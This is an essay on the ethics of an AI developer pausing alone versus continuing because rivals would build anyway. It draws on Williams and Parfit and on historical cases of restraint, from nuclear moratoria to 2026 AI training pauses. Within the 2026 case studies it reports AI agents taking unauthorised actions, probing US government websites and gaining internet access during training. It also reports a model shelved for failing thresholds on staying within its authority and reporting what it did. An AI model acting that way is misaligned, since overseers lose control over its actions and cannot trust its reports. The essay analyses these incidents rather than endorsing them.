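Williams thinks this is the wrong answer because it leaves out the idea that people have a special responsibility for their own actions. Consequentialism makes people just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they bring about. George would therefore have to drop his opposition to these weapons, which may be one of the central commitments of his life, as soon as someone else's plans made that the efficient choice. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and his convictions.

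But Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his other example, a traveller called Jim meets an army captain who is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one, and the captives beg Jim to agree. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though he doesn't find it obvious. He gives no rule for telling the two cases apart. One clear difference is that Jim would certainly save nineteen people who are standing in front of him, while George would slow some research by an unknown amount.

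Consequentialists usually reply that refusing is self-indulgent. Glover discusses what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said that the lie might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. If refusing makes things worse, someone who follows this principle keeps his own hands clean, and other people will probably suffer for it. Williams had anticipated the charge of self-indulgence, which treats George's revulsion as an unpleasant feeling to be weighed against other feelings, when to George it expresses a judgement that the work is wrong. Calling him squeamish doesn't show that he has judged wrongly. Glover answers that people can re-examine such judgements without losing their integrity. Someone disgusted by experiments on animals, for example, might think about medical research and decide that the first reaction was excessive. That seems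 right, but George might re-examine his judgement and still conclude that the work is wrong.

Williams's argument fits a person choosing a job better than a company deciding what to make, since a company doesn't have convictions in the way George does. But his point about responsibility applies to both. If Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. Jim's refusal would give the captain an opportunity to kill, but would not make him do it. Likewise, a careless developer remains responsible for what it builds after a careful one has stopped.

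### When every developer cites the others

*Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984), describes a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If we look only at the effects of each act, neither person did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit's solution was that an act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody by itself, because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In an example from Tomlin (2022), five people stab Julius Caesar at once. They would be such a group if any one of their blows would have been enough to kill him.

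Suppose there are three AI developers, each of which would build a dangerous system even if the other two stopped. Each can truthfully say "if we had stopped, someone would have built it anyway". The claim is false of the three as a group, because if they had all stopped, nobody would have been left to build the system. A single developer can take the others' conduct as given, but the group can't do that with its own conduct. The three could reply that a fourth developer abroad would have built it. If that were so, the claim would be true of the three but still false of all four.

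Parfit later decided that part of his solution was a mistake. In his unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he argues that the two killers act wrongly together, even though neither acts wrongly alone when each act is judged by what it changed. He sees no contradiction in this, since a group can be strong even if each member is weak. He treats blame as a separate question.

This doesn't leave each developer free to carry on. What a developer should do depends on what would happen if it alone changed course. Parfit pictures such a change as a move across a landscape where higher ground is better.

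| If one developer stops alone | Parfit's picture | What a consequentialist developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls | On a slope | Stop |
| Risk stays the same | In a flat valley | Stop, if there is any chance that enough others will and trying costs nothing |
| Risk rises | On a lower peak | Stop only if the others are likely enough to stop too |

According to the ceding-ground argument, developers could reach a better outcome together, but one that pursues it alone makes things worse. Parfit held in 1984 that even in such cases, doing the best one can alone may not be enough. In his view, people should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better together, and if they could persuade that group to act, they ought to do so. By this standard, a developer that could persuade its rivals to stop but doesn't try can't use their refusal to justify continuing.

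Parfit also considers a version in which each killer shoots only because he believes the other is about to. If they agreed on this beforehand, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because that made the other's shot more likely. The same reasoning applies to a developer that helped start a race. It may now be unable to change its rivals' determination, but its earlier choices helped produce it. Williams acknowledges that examples like his hide this kind of history, because they present the situation as already under way.

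*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a related argument about AI companies. It imagines a company, OpenMind, that has created Emma, a whole-brain emulation (a working digital copy of a human brain). OpenMind might try to justify wronging Emma by pointing to its competition. The paper calls this reasoning "perversely self-fulfilling", because if every company acted on it, they would intensify the competition they feared. It also places a special burden on the leading company not to contribute to the race. It grants that this may not settle the matter, and a company whose rivals really are racing does have a problem, even if their reasons are as circular as its own. But the leader has the most influence over whether the race continues. Williams thought George was too obscure for his choice to set a precedent, which isn't true of a leading AI company.

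### Permitted, required or blameless

Someone who says "they would build it anyway" might mean that carrying on is permitted, so it is not wrong; that it is required, so stopping would be wrong; or that it is blameless, so nobody can fairly hold it against the developer even if it was wrong.

If a developer's choice makes no difference to the outcome, a consequentialist has no reason to prefer building to stopping, so both are permitted. A company could have a consequentialist duty to build only if stopping would make things worse. In that case, a strict consequentialist would say the company must build, because the right act is always the one with the best outcome. By the same reasoning, George must take the job even if he doesn't want to. Other people can hold that George may either take the job or refuse it. Similarly, someone could accept that a lone pause would raise total risk and still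 think a company is entitled to pause.

Blame depends on what people had reason to believe. In another of Parfit's examples, floodwater threatens ten miners who are all in one of two shafts, with equal odds for each. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. The rescuers should close the third, because each of the others saves only five on average. If they had known where the miners were, they could have saved all ten by closing a different gate. But they made the right choice on their evidence, and nobody should blame them for the one death.

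A developer might similarly be blameless for building a system it should not have built, if it had good reason to think its rivals would go ahead. The belief has to be reasonable as well as sincere, and a company that profits from the belief should check it especially carefully. A developer might also do the right thing and still deserve blame, for example if it would have continued for the money even if its rivals had stopped. Blame also doesn't shrink as more companies join in. Parfit says his two murderers don't each deserve half the blame a single murderer would.

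Glover adds that judging an act differs from judging the person who does it. We can admire people who refuse to take part and still think they chose wrongly.

### How far the defence of taking part reaches

The best defence of taking part is that a careful participant lowers the expected harm. *The replaceability effect*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that what your choices bring about matters more than what you do directly. For example, you wouldn't push paramedics aside to treat your injured parents yourself. The philosopher William MacAskill uses similar reasoning in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014) to defend taking a lucrative but morally controversial job and giving much of the pay to charity. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) applies the idea to AI, arguing that developers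 with better intentions have an important reason "to not hold back too much", so that their systems can offset those of less well-intentioned organisations. If their systems can do this, refusing to build them harms people, and anyone who defends refusal on grounds of integrity has to explain why those people should bear the consequences.

The strongest reply to "someone else would build it anyway" is that the same argument would justify joining almost any harmful enterprise. A torturer could say that the next man would be crueller. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre blog criticises MacAskill for leaving out the harm that jobs such as banking do. It argues that the people who turned mortgages into securities together did more damage than they could undo by giving everything they earned to charity. Yet each of them could have said that someone else would take the job.

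The defence only works if a replacement exists. 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) partly withdrew the organisation's earlier advice, because when someone turns down a skilled job, often nobody suitable fills it. It also warned against using the argument to ignore direct harm. Even when there is a replacement, Todd (2012), in *The Replaceability Issue in the Ethics of Career Choice*, argues that comparing the two candidates is too simple, because the replacement leaves another post open, someone else fills that, and so on. For instance, if George's rival would otherwise have worked on something worse than chemical weapons, George might do more good by letting him have the job.

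The participant also has to behave differently from the replacement. The older chemist wanted George because George would be less zealous. If George took the job and worked as hard as his rival would have, he would lose his justification for being there. Similarly, a developer that claims to be more careful than a competitor can't use this defence for anything it does just as recklessly.

The reply also has limits. It is weaker against someone who takes a torturer's job and secretly lets prisoners escape than against someone who says he makes no difference, since a torturer who does exactly what his replacement would do helps nobody. Jim's case shows that taking part in something terrible can be right when it would certainly prevent something much worse. An absolute ban on taking part would rule that out, and Glover doubts that anyone could say which acts to ban without appealing to consequences.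 The reply is strongest when the participant would itself do grave harm and any reduction in total harm would be small or uncertain.

Parfit's test for who belongs to the harmful group suggests that the defence is also limited to developers that would stop if their rivals did. The test picks out the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting differently. If a careful developer would have stopped when its rivals did, the rivals could have prevented the harm by stopping, so the group doesn't include the careful developer. If it would have carried on anyway, the rivals could not have prevented the harm without it, so it belongs to the group along with them.

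## What happened when a company or country held back first

A developer that cites its rivals as a reason not to pause is predicting that they would continue even if it stopped. A few companies and states have held back first, so there is some evidence on whether such predictions are right. The best evidence would come from a case where one side made a real sacrifice and its rivals could see it in time to react, but most known cases do not meet both conditions.

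### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's summer pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. The company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

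Much of OpenAI's work continued, including smaller training runs, other research and customer products. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The delay to its research was probably a larger sacrifice, but OpenAI has not put a figure on it.

OpenAI's two-week pause was already over when the company announced it on August 18. Rivals had some warning, because Altman had said in late July that the break-in forced the company to pause training. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that on August 7 OpenAI also said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. A week later, Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report,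 according to Axios.

Anthropic had also been holding back. Its agents had taken unauthorised actions in incidents it disclosed in July. It then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning on them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic revealed these measures only on September 1. By then most of the training had resumed, though Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says some high-risk training environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

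Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, slowed down at about the same time, which is not what the ceding-ground argument predicts. But the overlap is poor evidence that one company's restraint caused the other's. Anthropic was reacting to its own incidents, and its pause probably began before OpenAI's announcement. The companies also shared many pressures. Staff at both had signed "Pacing the Frontier", and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have quit without a pause.

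Neither company stopped releasing models for long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 shortly before OpenAI's Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, and Astra came out about two weeks after the August announcement.

OpenAI's next pause was broader but shorter. On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access during training, and OpenAI stopped that training run. IANS reported that OpenAI later extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to halt development to September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed separate incidents involving government websites. Training resumed on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On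 those dates, the original run stopped for about eleven days and the rest for about six. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its containment, and it fixed the flaws they found.

This time rivals learned of the pause while it was happening, and none of them announced a matching one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in the second half of September. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 but at first gave access only to trusted cybersecurity defenders, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース13選* (2026), a Japanese weekly news digest. But OpenAI was releasing models too. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) lists GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol among the month's launches. A company can release a model it has already trained while its training clusters are idle, so we can't tell from these launches who was training what. Six days is also very little time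 for a competitor to decide to stop its own training, so the lack of a response is almost no evidence of how rivals would react to a six-month pause.

OpenAI made a more visible sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *你放假，AI在进化* ("AI evolved while you were on holiday"; Liang, 2026) reports that the model missed two safety thresholds, for staying within its authority and for telling users clearly what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol instead, which it said came close to the existing GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. By December a later Astra was close behind Anthropic's best model in the ranking that Qi discusses, so OpenAI was still in the leading group after a summer and autumn of pauses.

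Outsiders had only OpenAI's word that training had stopped during both pauses. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. Reuters reported that OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

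### Other sacrifices by AI companies

The Chinese company Moonshot limited a model's hacking ability rather than pausing development. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor.

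Anyone can now download Moonshot's model and test it, but outsiders can't confirm what the company left out of the training data. They can also train the model further on the omitted material, which may undo the restraint. No rival is known to have followed Moonshot's example.

Even so, the case counts against the assumption that Chinese developers never sacrifice capability for safety. It does not show that Moonshot is careful in general. According to FORSMILE, OpenAI said a few weeks before the release that it had blocked an organised campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning, and that it believed people linked to Moonshot were at the centre of it.

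Anthropic's earliest example of restraint was the first version of Claude. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company says it trained the model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became famous. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

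Anthropic gave up the chance to release the first hugely popular chatbot and kept a strong model off the market for about a year. But it did so quietly, so rivals couldn't reciprocate. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023), Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported that OpenAI hurried its chatbot out partly because executives feared that competitors would release theirs first. If Anthropic had announced that it was waiting, OpenAI might have felt less rushed, or it might have hurried more because it knew a competitor already had a working model. The decision delayed Claude, but it didn't delay the arrival of popular chatbots by much, if at all. We also have only Anthropic's account of its motives, and a small company without a finished product had other reasons to wait.

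In September 2026, Anthropic publicly committed to admitting embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei writes that the evaluators have since begun work. This doesn't slow Anthropic much, but it makes it easier for bad news to get out.

If Amodei is right that rivals copy good practices, other companies should follow. So far they have mostly expressed agreement. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed his September essay, but the statements Berkowitz quotes include no promise to let evaluators in, and Berkowitz doubted that the companies agreed on what the term meant. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's pilot review with METR and Redwood, though it covers one system rather than giving continuing access to the company. OpenAI went first on outside investigation of incidents, bringing in METR and Redwood after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic then arranged a METR review of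 its own incidents, which is slight evidence that companies copy each other, but this practice requires little sacrifice.

### Osgood's proposal

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were too suspicious of each other to begin with a treaty, because each saw the other's offers as tricks. He proposed that one of them make a small concession first and use it to build trust. He called this method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

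The first side announces a concession in advance and explains that it is part of a deliberate effort to reduce tension. It invites the other side to make a concession in return, which can be of a different kind. It then carries out its own concession on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything, and in a way that the other side can check. If the other side doesn't respond, the first side keeps making small concessions for a while. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If the other side takes advantage, the first side responds firmly, but only enough to restore the earlier position.

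The concessions have to be small enough that the first side stays safe even if the other gives nothing back. Osgood's version required keeping enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against an attack. An AI developer would presumably have to give up only part of its lead at each step.

Among the AI cases, Anthropic's embedded evaluators come closest to a GRIT initiative, because the company announced the step in advance, took it regardless of what others did and urged rivals to do the same. OpenAI's summer pause was not a GRIT initiative, because the company announced it afterwards, invited no particular reply and offered no way to check it. Moonshot also removed its data without inviting a reply.

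### The biologists' moratorium and Nixon's renunciation

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten other scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

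The moratorium lasted about seven months, until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules graded by risk. Berg later wrote that scientists had observed it universally. Nobody inspected laboratories, but the field was small and researchers depended on the same journals and a few public funders, so a scientist who broke the moratorium would have found it hard to take credit for the results.

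The biologists gave up much less than a frontier developer would by pausing. They could continue most of their research, and few of them had commercial products or investors waiting. The signatories included many of the leading people in the field, so when they stopped, much of their competition stopped too. The moratorium resembles a joint pause by the leading AI laboratories more than a pause by one of them. Berg's postponement in 1971 was unilateral, and it led to a general pause only after three years of discussion and then the letter.

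On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. He did not make the decision conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same. Tucker (2002), in *A Farewell to Germs*, explains that officials had come to consider the weapons militarily unreliable, and that a country with nuclear weapons did not need them to deter an attack. The United States also had an interest in discouraging poorer countries from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing.

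The decision seemed successful at first. The Soviet Union joined the negotiations for the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it in 1972, and more than a hundred countries eventually joined the treaty. But the treaty had no inspection system, and in the early 1970s the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

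In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

After Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own, which is something like what the ceding-ground argument predicts. This doesn't show that Nixon's decision caused the expansion, because the Soviet programme was already decades old and its scientists were excited by the new genetic engineering. Many Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating. The United States was not obviously less safe for having stopped, since its nuclear weapons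 still deterred an attack and the treaty banning biological weapons helped make them disreputable elsewhere. A company whose main product is AI has no substitute comparable to those nuclear weapons if it stops development.

Nixon's decision meets some of Osgood's conditions, because he announced it and carried it out without waiting for a promise. But the United States then accepted a Soviet signature on an agreement even though it could not check whether the Soviet Union was complying, so it could not adjust its later steps to what the Soviet Union did.

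### Nuclear tests and short-range nuclear weapons

The Soviet Union finished a series of nuclear tests in March 1958, then announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. They carried on with their planned tests. President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a test ban were due to begin, if the Soviet Union did not test either. The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn, but after two more Soviet tests in early November, all three countries stopped.

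The unilateral halt got no reply within six months, while the conditional offer led to a moratorium of almost three years. The condition alone doesn't explain the difference. By August, a conference of experts had concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests, and public alarm about fallout was growing.

Each side could easily detect a large explosion in the atmosphere, but small underground explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes, and the talks stalled over inspections. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union announced its return to testing at the end of August 1961 and set off the first bomb a day or so later. Dozens more followed that autumn, including the largest explosion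 ever made. The Soviet Union had clearly prepared for these tests while the moratorium was still in force. The Americans knew immediately that the moratorium was over, but their laboratories took months to get ready for a full series of atmospheric tests.

Preparation would be a problem for an AI pause too. A developer could keep its promise not to train while buying chips, assembling data and designing the next run, then restart well ahead of a rival that had moved its staff to other work.

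A better example of Osgood's method came two years later. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. *The Kennedy Experiment* (Etzioni, 1967) traces the conciliatory moves both sides made over the following months. The Soviet Union published Kennedy's speech in full and said it would stop producing strategic bombers, and by August the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. Kennedy's step was modest, because the United States had completed a large series of atmospheric tests the year before. It also came after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, which weakens Etzioni's case for the method because it is hard to separate the effect of the gestures from that of the fear.

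On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, off its ships and attack submarines. Bush invited the Soviet Union to respond in kind. Eight days later, Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev announced very similar withdrawals and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (Koch, 2012) describes how quickly the two governments acted without negotiating a treaty, which would have taken years.

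Among the cases involving states, the nuclear cuts that Bush and Gorbachev announced in 1991 fit Osgood's model best, although Bush began with a very large step instead of a small one. They are also the most encouraging case, since thousands of weapons left service. But both leaders wanted to make the cuts anyway. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, which left the American weapons in Europe with few targets, and the failed coup in Moscow that August had made both governments worry about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke up. The cuts had almost no verification, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises.

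### Comparing the cases

| Who held back first | What they gave up | For how long | Could rivals check? | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | No | Anthropic paused some training after its own incidents |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use of its top models | About 6–11 days | No | Announced no matching halt |
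| Moonshot, 2026 | About a sixth of a gain in hacking ability | Until someone retrains the model | The score, but not the data | No known reply |
| Anthropic, 2022 | An early release of Claude | About a year | No, and they weren't told | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| Anthropic, from September 2026 | Some secrecy | Continuing | Partly | Mostly expressed agreement |
| Biologists, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment | Seven months | Partly, through publications | Complied |
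| United States, 1969 | Biological weapons | Permanently | Soviet compliance, no | The Soviet Union signed a treaty and cheated |
| Nuclear powers, 1958–61 | Nuclear tests | Almost three years | Large tests, yes | Stopped, then the Soviet Union resumed |
| United States, 1991 | Most tactical nuclear weapons | Permanently, for most | Hardly | The Soviet Union matched it within eight days |

Nine cases are far too few to estimate the probability that rivals will reciprocate. They are not independent, because two come from OpenAI, two come from Anthropic and three involve the same pair of superpowers. The sample is also biased, because companies and governments tend to hold back when it is easy and to publicise restraint that makes them look good. A laboratory that quietly delayed a model and then went bankrupt would probably not appear in the table. None of the cases involves a frontier developer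 that stopped all its training for months with its rivals' knowledge, so none directly tests the pause that people argue about.

Rivals sometimes respond to restraint, as when other scientists followed Berg and Gorbachev followed Bush, but they don't always. Those who did usually had their own reasons to want the same thing. A developer thinking of pausing alone would therefore learn more by asking whether its rivals are privately worried than by asking whether they are generally cooperative. In the summer of 2026, several developers were privately worried.

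Rivals' ability to verify restraint seems to have affected how these cases ended more than how they began. Bush and Gorbachev managed without inspections because neither had much to gain by cheating. The Soviet government thought it could gain by cheating on biological weapons, and it kept its program secret for well over a decade. When the moratorium on nuclear testing ended, the Americans detected the large tests at once and could respond. AI training is closer to biological weapons research in this respect, because it produces no signal as obvious as a large nuclear explosion.

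The length of a pause and the number of rivals make the AI case even harder. Goodwill can be enough to sustain a two-week pause, and a company that misjudges its competitors can catch up. Over several months, every participant has more to lose and more time to prepare to break the agreement. The nuclear moratorium had three members and still had to contend with France, which did not consider itself bound by an agreement it had not made. If the leading American laboratories paused, Chinese developers would be in much the same position as France.

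## The 2023 open letter asking every laboratory to pause

A careful developer that pauses alone may lose ground to careless ones, but it would lose much less if they all paused together. The best-known attempt to bring about a joint pause was an open letter dated March 22, 2023, and made public a week later. The letter's date was eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote the letter after consulting AI experts including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

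### What the signatories wanted

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. Laboratories could continue other research and keep selling their existing models. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories couldn't arrange the pause quickly.

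During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, settle who was liable for harm and fund safety research. The signatories cited OpenAI's recent statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast their use of computing power grew, and said that point had come.

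It was hard to say what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in. But OpenAI had refused to disclose that figure for GPT-4, citing competition and safety (Gizmodo, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*). A rival that wanted to comply would have had to guess the limit.

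The phrase "all key actors" made the letter a request for a joint pause. The organisers believed that the laboratories would like to pause but found it hard to stop alone because they felt pressure to keep up with one another. They thought a public commitment by all the laboratories would relieve that pressure.

Yet the letter did not make one laboratory's pause conditional on another's. It named no companies, set no deadline for them to agree, and did not specify how many had to agree or who would check on them. A chief executive who fully agreed with the letter could pause and hope the others followed, or wait for them to go first. If they all waited, training would continue even though each preferred a general pause. The letter's only remedy for this was a government moratorium, which no government had ready.

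In practice, the burden would also have been very uneven. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argued that OpenAI might be the only laboratory that could train a model beyond GPT-4 in the next six months. Its competitors could use that time to build models as good as GPT-4, and OpenAI might respond with an even larger training run once the pause ended. A joint pause on these terms could therefore have felt to OpenAI much like a unilateral one.

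OpenAI could probably have paused for six months without losing its lead. The organisers said that was too short for other countries to catch up, and even its American rivals Google and Anthropic did not release models widely considered equal to GPT-4 until early 2024, almost a year after GPT-4 came out. Google would also have had to pause training, because it was working on its Gemini models in the spring of 2023.

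### Who signed and who did not

The first people to sign included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Within days the organisers counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the letter's page now lists 31,810 signatures. Pranksters added early entries in the names of people who had not signed, and the organisers had to tighten their checks.

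The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta did not sign the letter. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported the launch. Two months later, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By signing, they publicly acknowledged that their technology might cause human extinction, but the statement, unlike the letter, did not ask them to pause training for six months or do anything else.

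Most signatories of the pause letter were not training frontier models themselves. They were asking others to stop, so even a very long list of signatures did little to reassure a laboratory that its competitors would pause.

### What the laboratories did

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April that an early draft had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, which made the letter "sort of silly". He added that OpenAI was building things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter omitted, and complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023).

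In May Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). If that was true, OpenAI came close to doing what the letter asked about training, simply because it wasn't ready to start. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it was true, and in February Morgan Stanley had concluded from Nvidia's chip sales that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. OpenAI also kept making GPT-4 more useful, for example with plugins that connected it to the internet. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) reported Altman's view that making models bigger was no longer the way forward. A pause defined by the size of training runs would not have covered improvements that came from other sources, such as plugins.

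Musk's behaviour did the most damage to the letter's reputation. He had incorporated an AI company, X.AI, in Nevada about two weeks before the letter's date. In April he talked of building "TruthGPT", in July he announced xAI, and in November the company released a chatbot called Grok. A limit set at the level of GPT-4 would not have held back a newcomer, so it was easy to conclude that he wanted his competitors to stop while he caught up. He might also have sincerely wanted everyone to pause but been unwilling to stay out of a race that was going ahead anyway. Because the letter asked nothing specific of its signatories, nobody could tell from his actions which explanation was right.

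### How the organisers judged it

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said six months after the letter that he had never expected an immediate pause. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He also told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were stuck in a "race to the bottom".

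*The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (Axios, 2023) observed that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, was by then talking about "slowing down" rather than a six-month pause. Axios thought the letter had made it normal to voice deep fears about AI. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

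A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote more bluntly in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and "if anything they have sped up". He concluded that safety would have to be imposed from outside the companies. He welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI testing, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit, and the European Union's AI Act.

It's hard to know how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT would have alarmed politicians even without the letter. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The letter probably made it more respectable to talk about stopping, but Tegmark had an obvious reason to describe that as the goal once the pause had failed.

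### Was six months too short?

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Writing in TIME on the day it came out, he said a six-month moratorium would be better than none. But he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, and that anyone who built it under current conditions would kill everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, countries would track every advanced chip sold and cap the computing power allowed for training, then lower the cap as algorithms improved. He also wanted them to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre in a country that had not joined.

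The organisers agreed that the work would take longer than six months. They hoped a pause would get companies to start coordinating and would build political support for the rest of the work. A short pause could also have been good practice for a longer one. Planned Obsolescence was unsure about this, because laboratories might go straight back to building powerful models and leave the public thinking the pause had been an empty gesture.

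The organisers chose a pause short enough to protect the leaders' position, but it was too short for the safety work they wanted done. Yudkowsky avoided that compromise by asking for far more, but he did not expect any government to adopt his proposal. He also thought companies couldn't carry it out unaided. He wrote that many AI researchers feared a catastrophe but carried on because others would, and that the rest of humanity had to help them solve this "collective action problem".

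### Did it distract from present harms?

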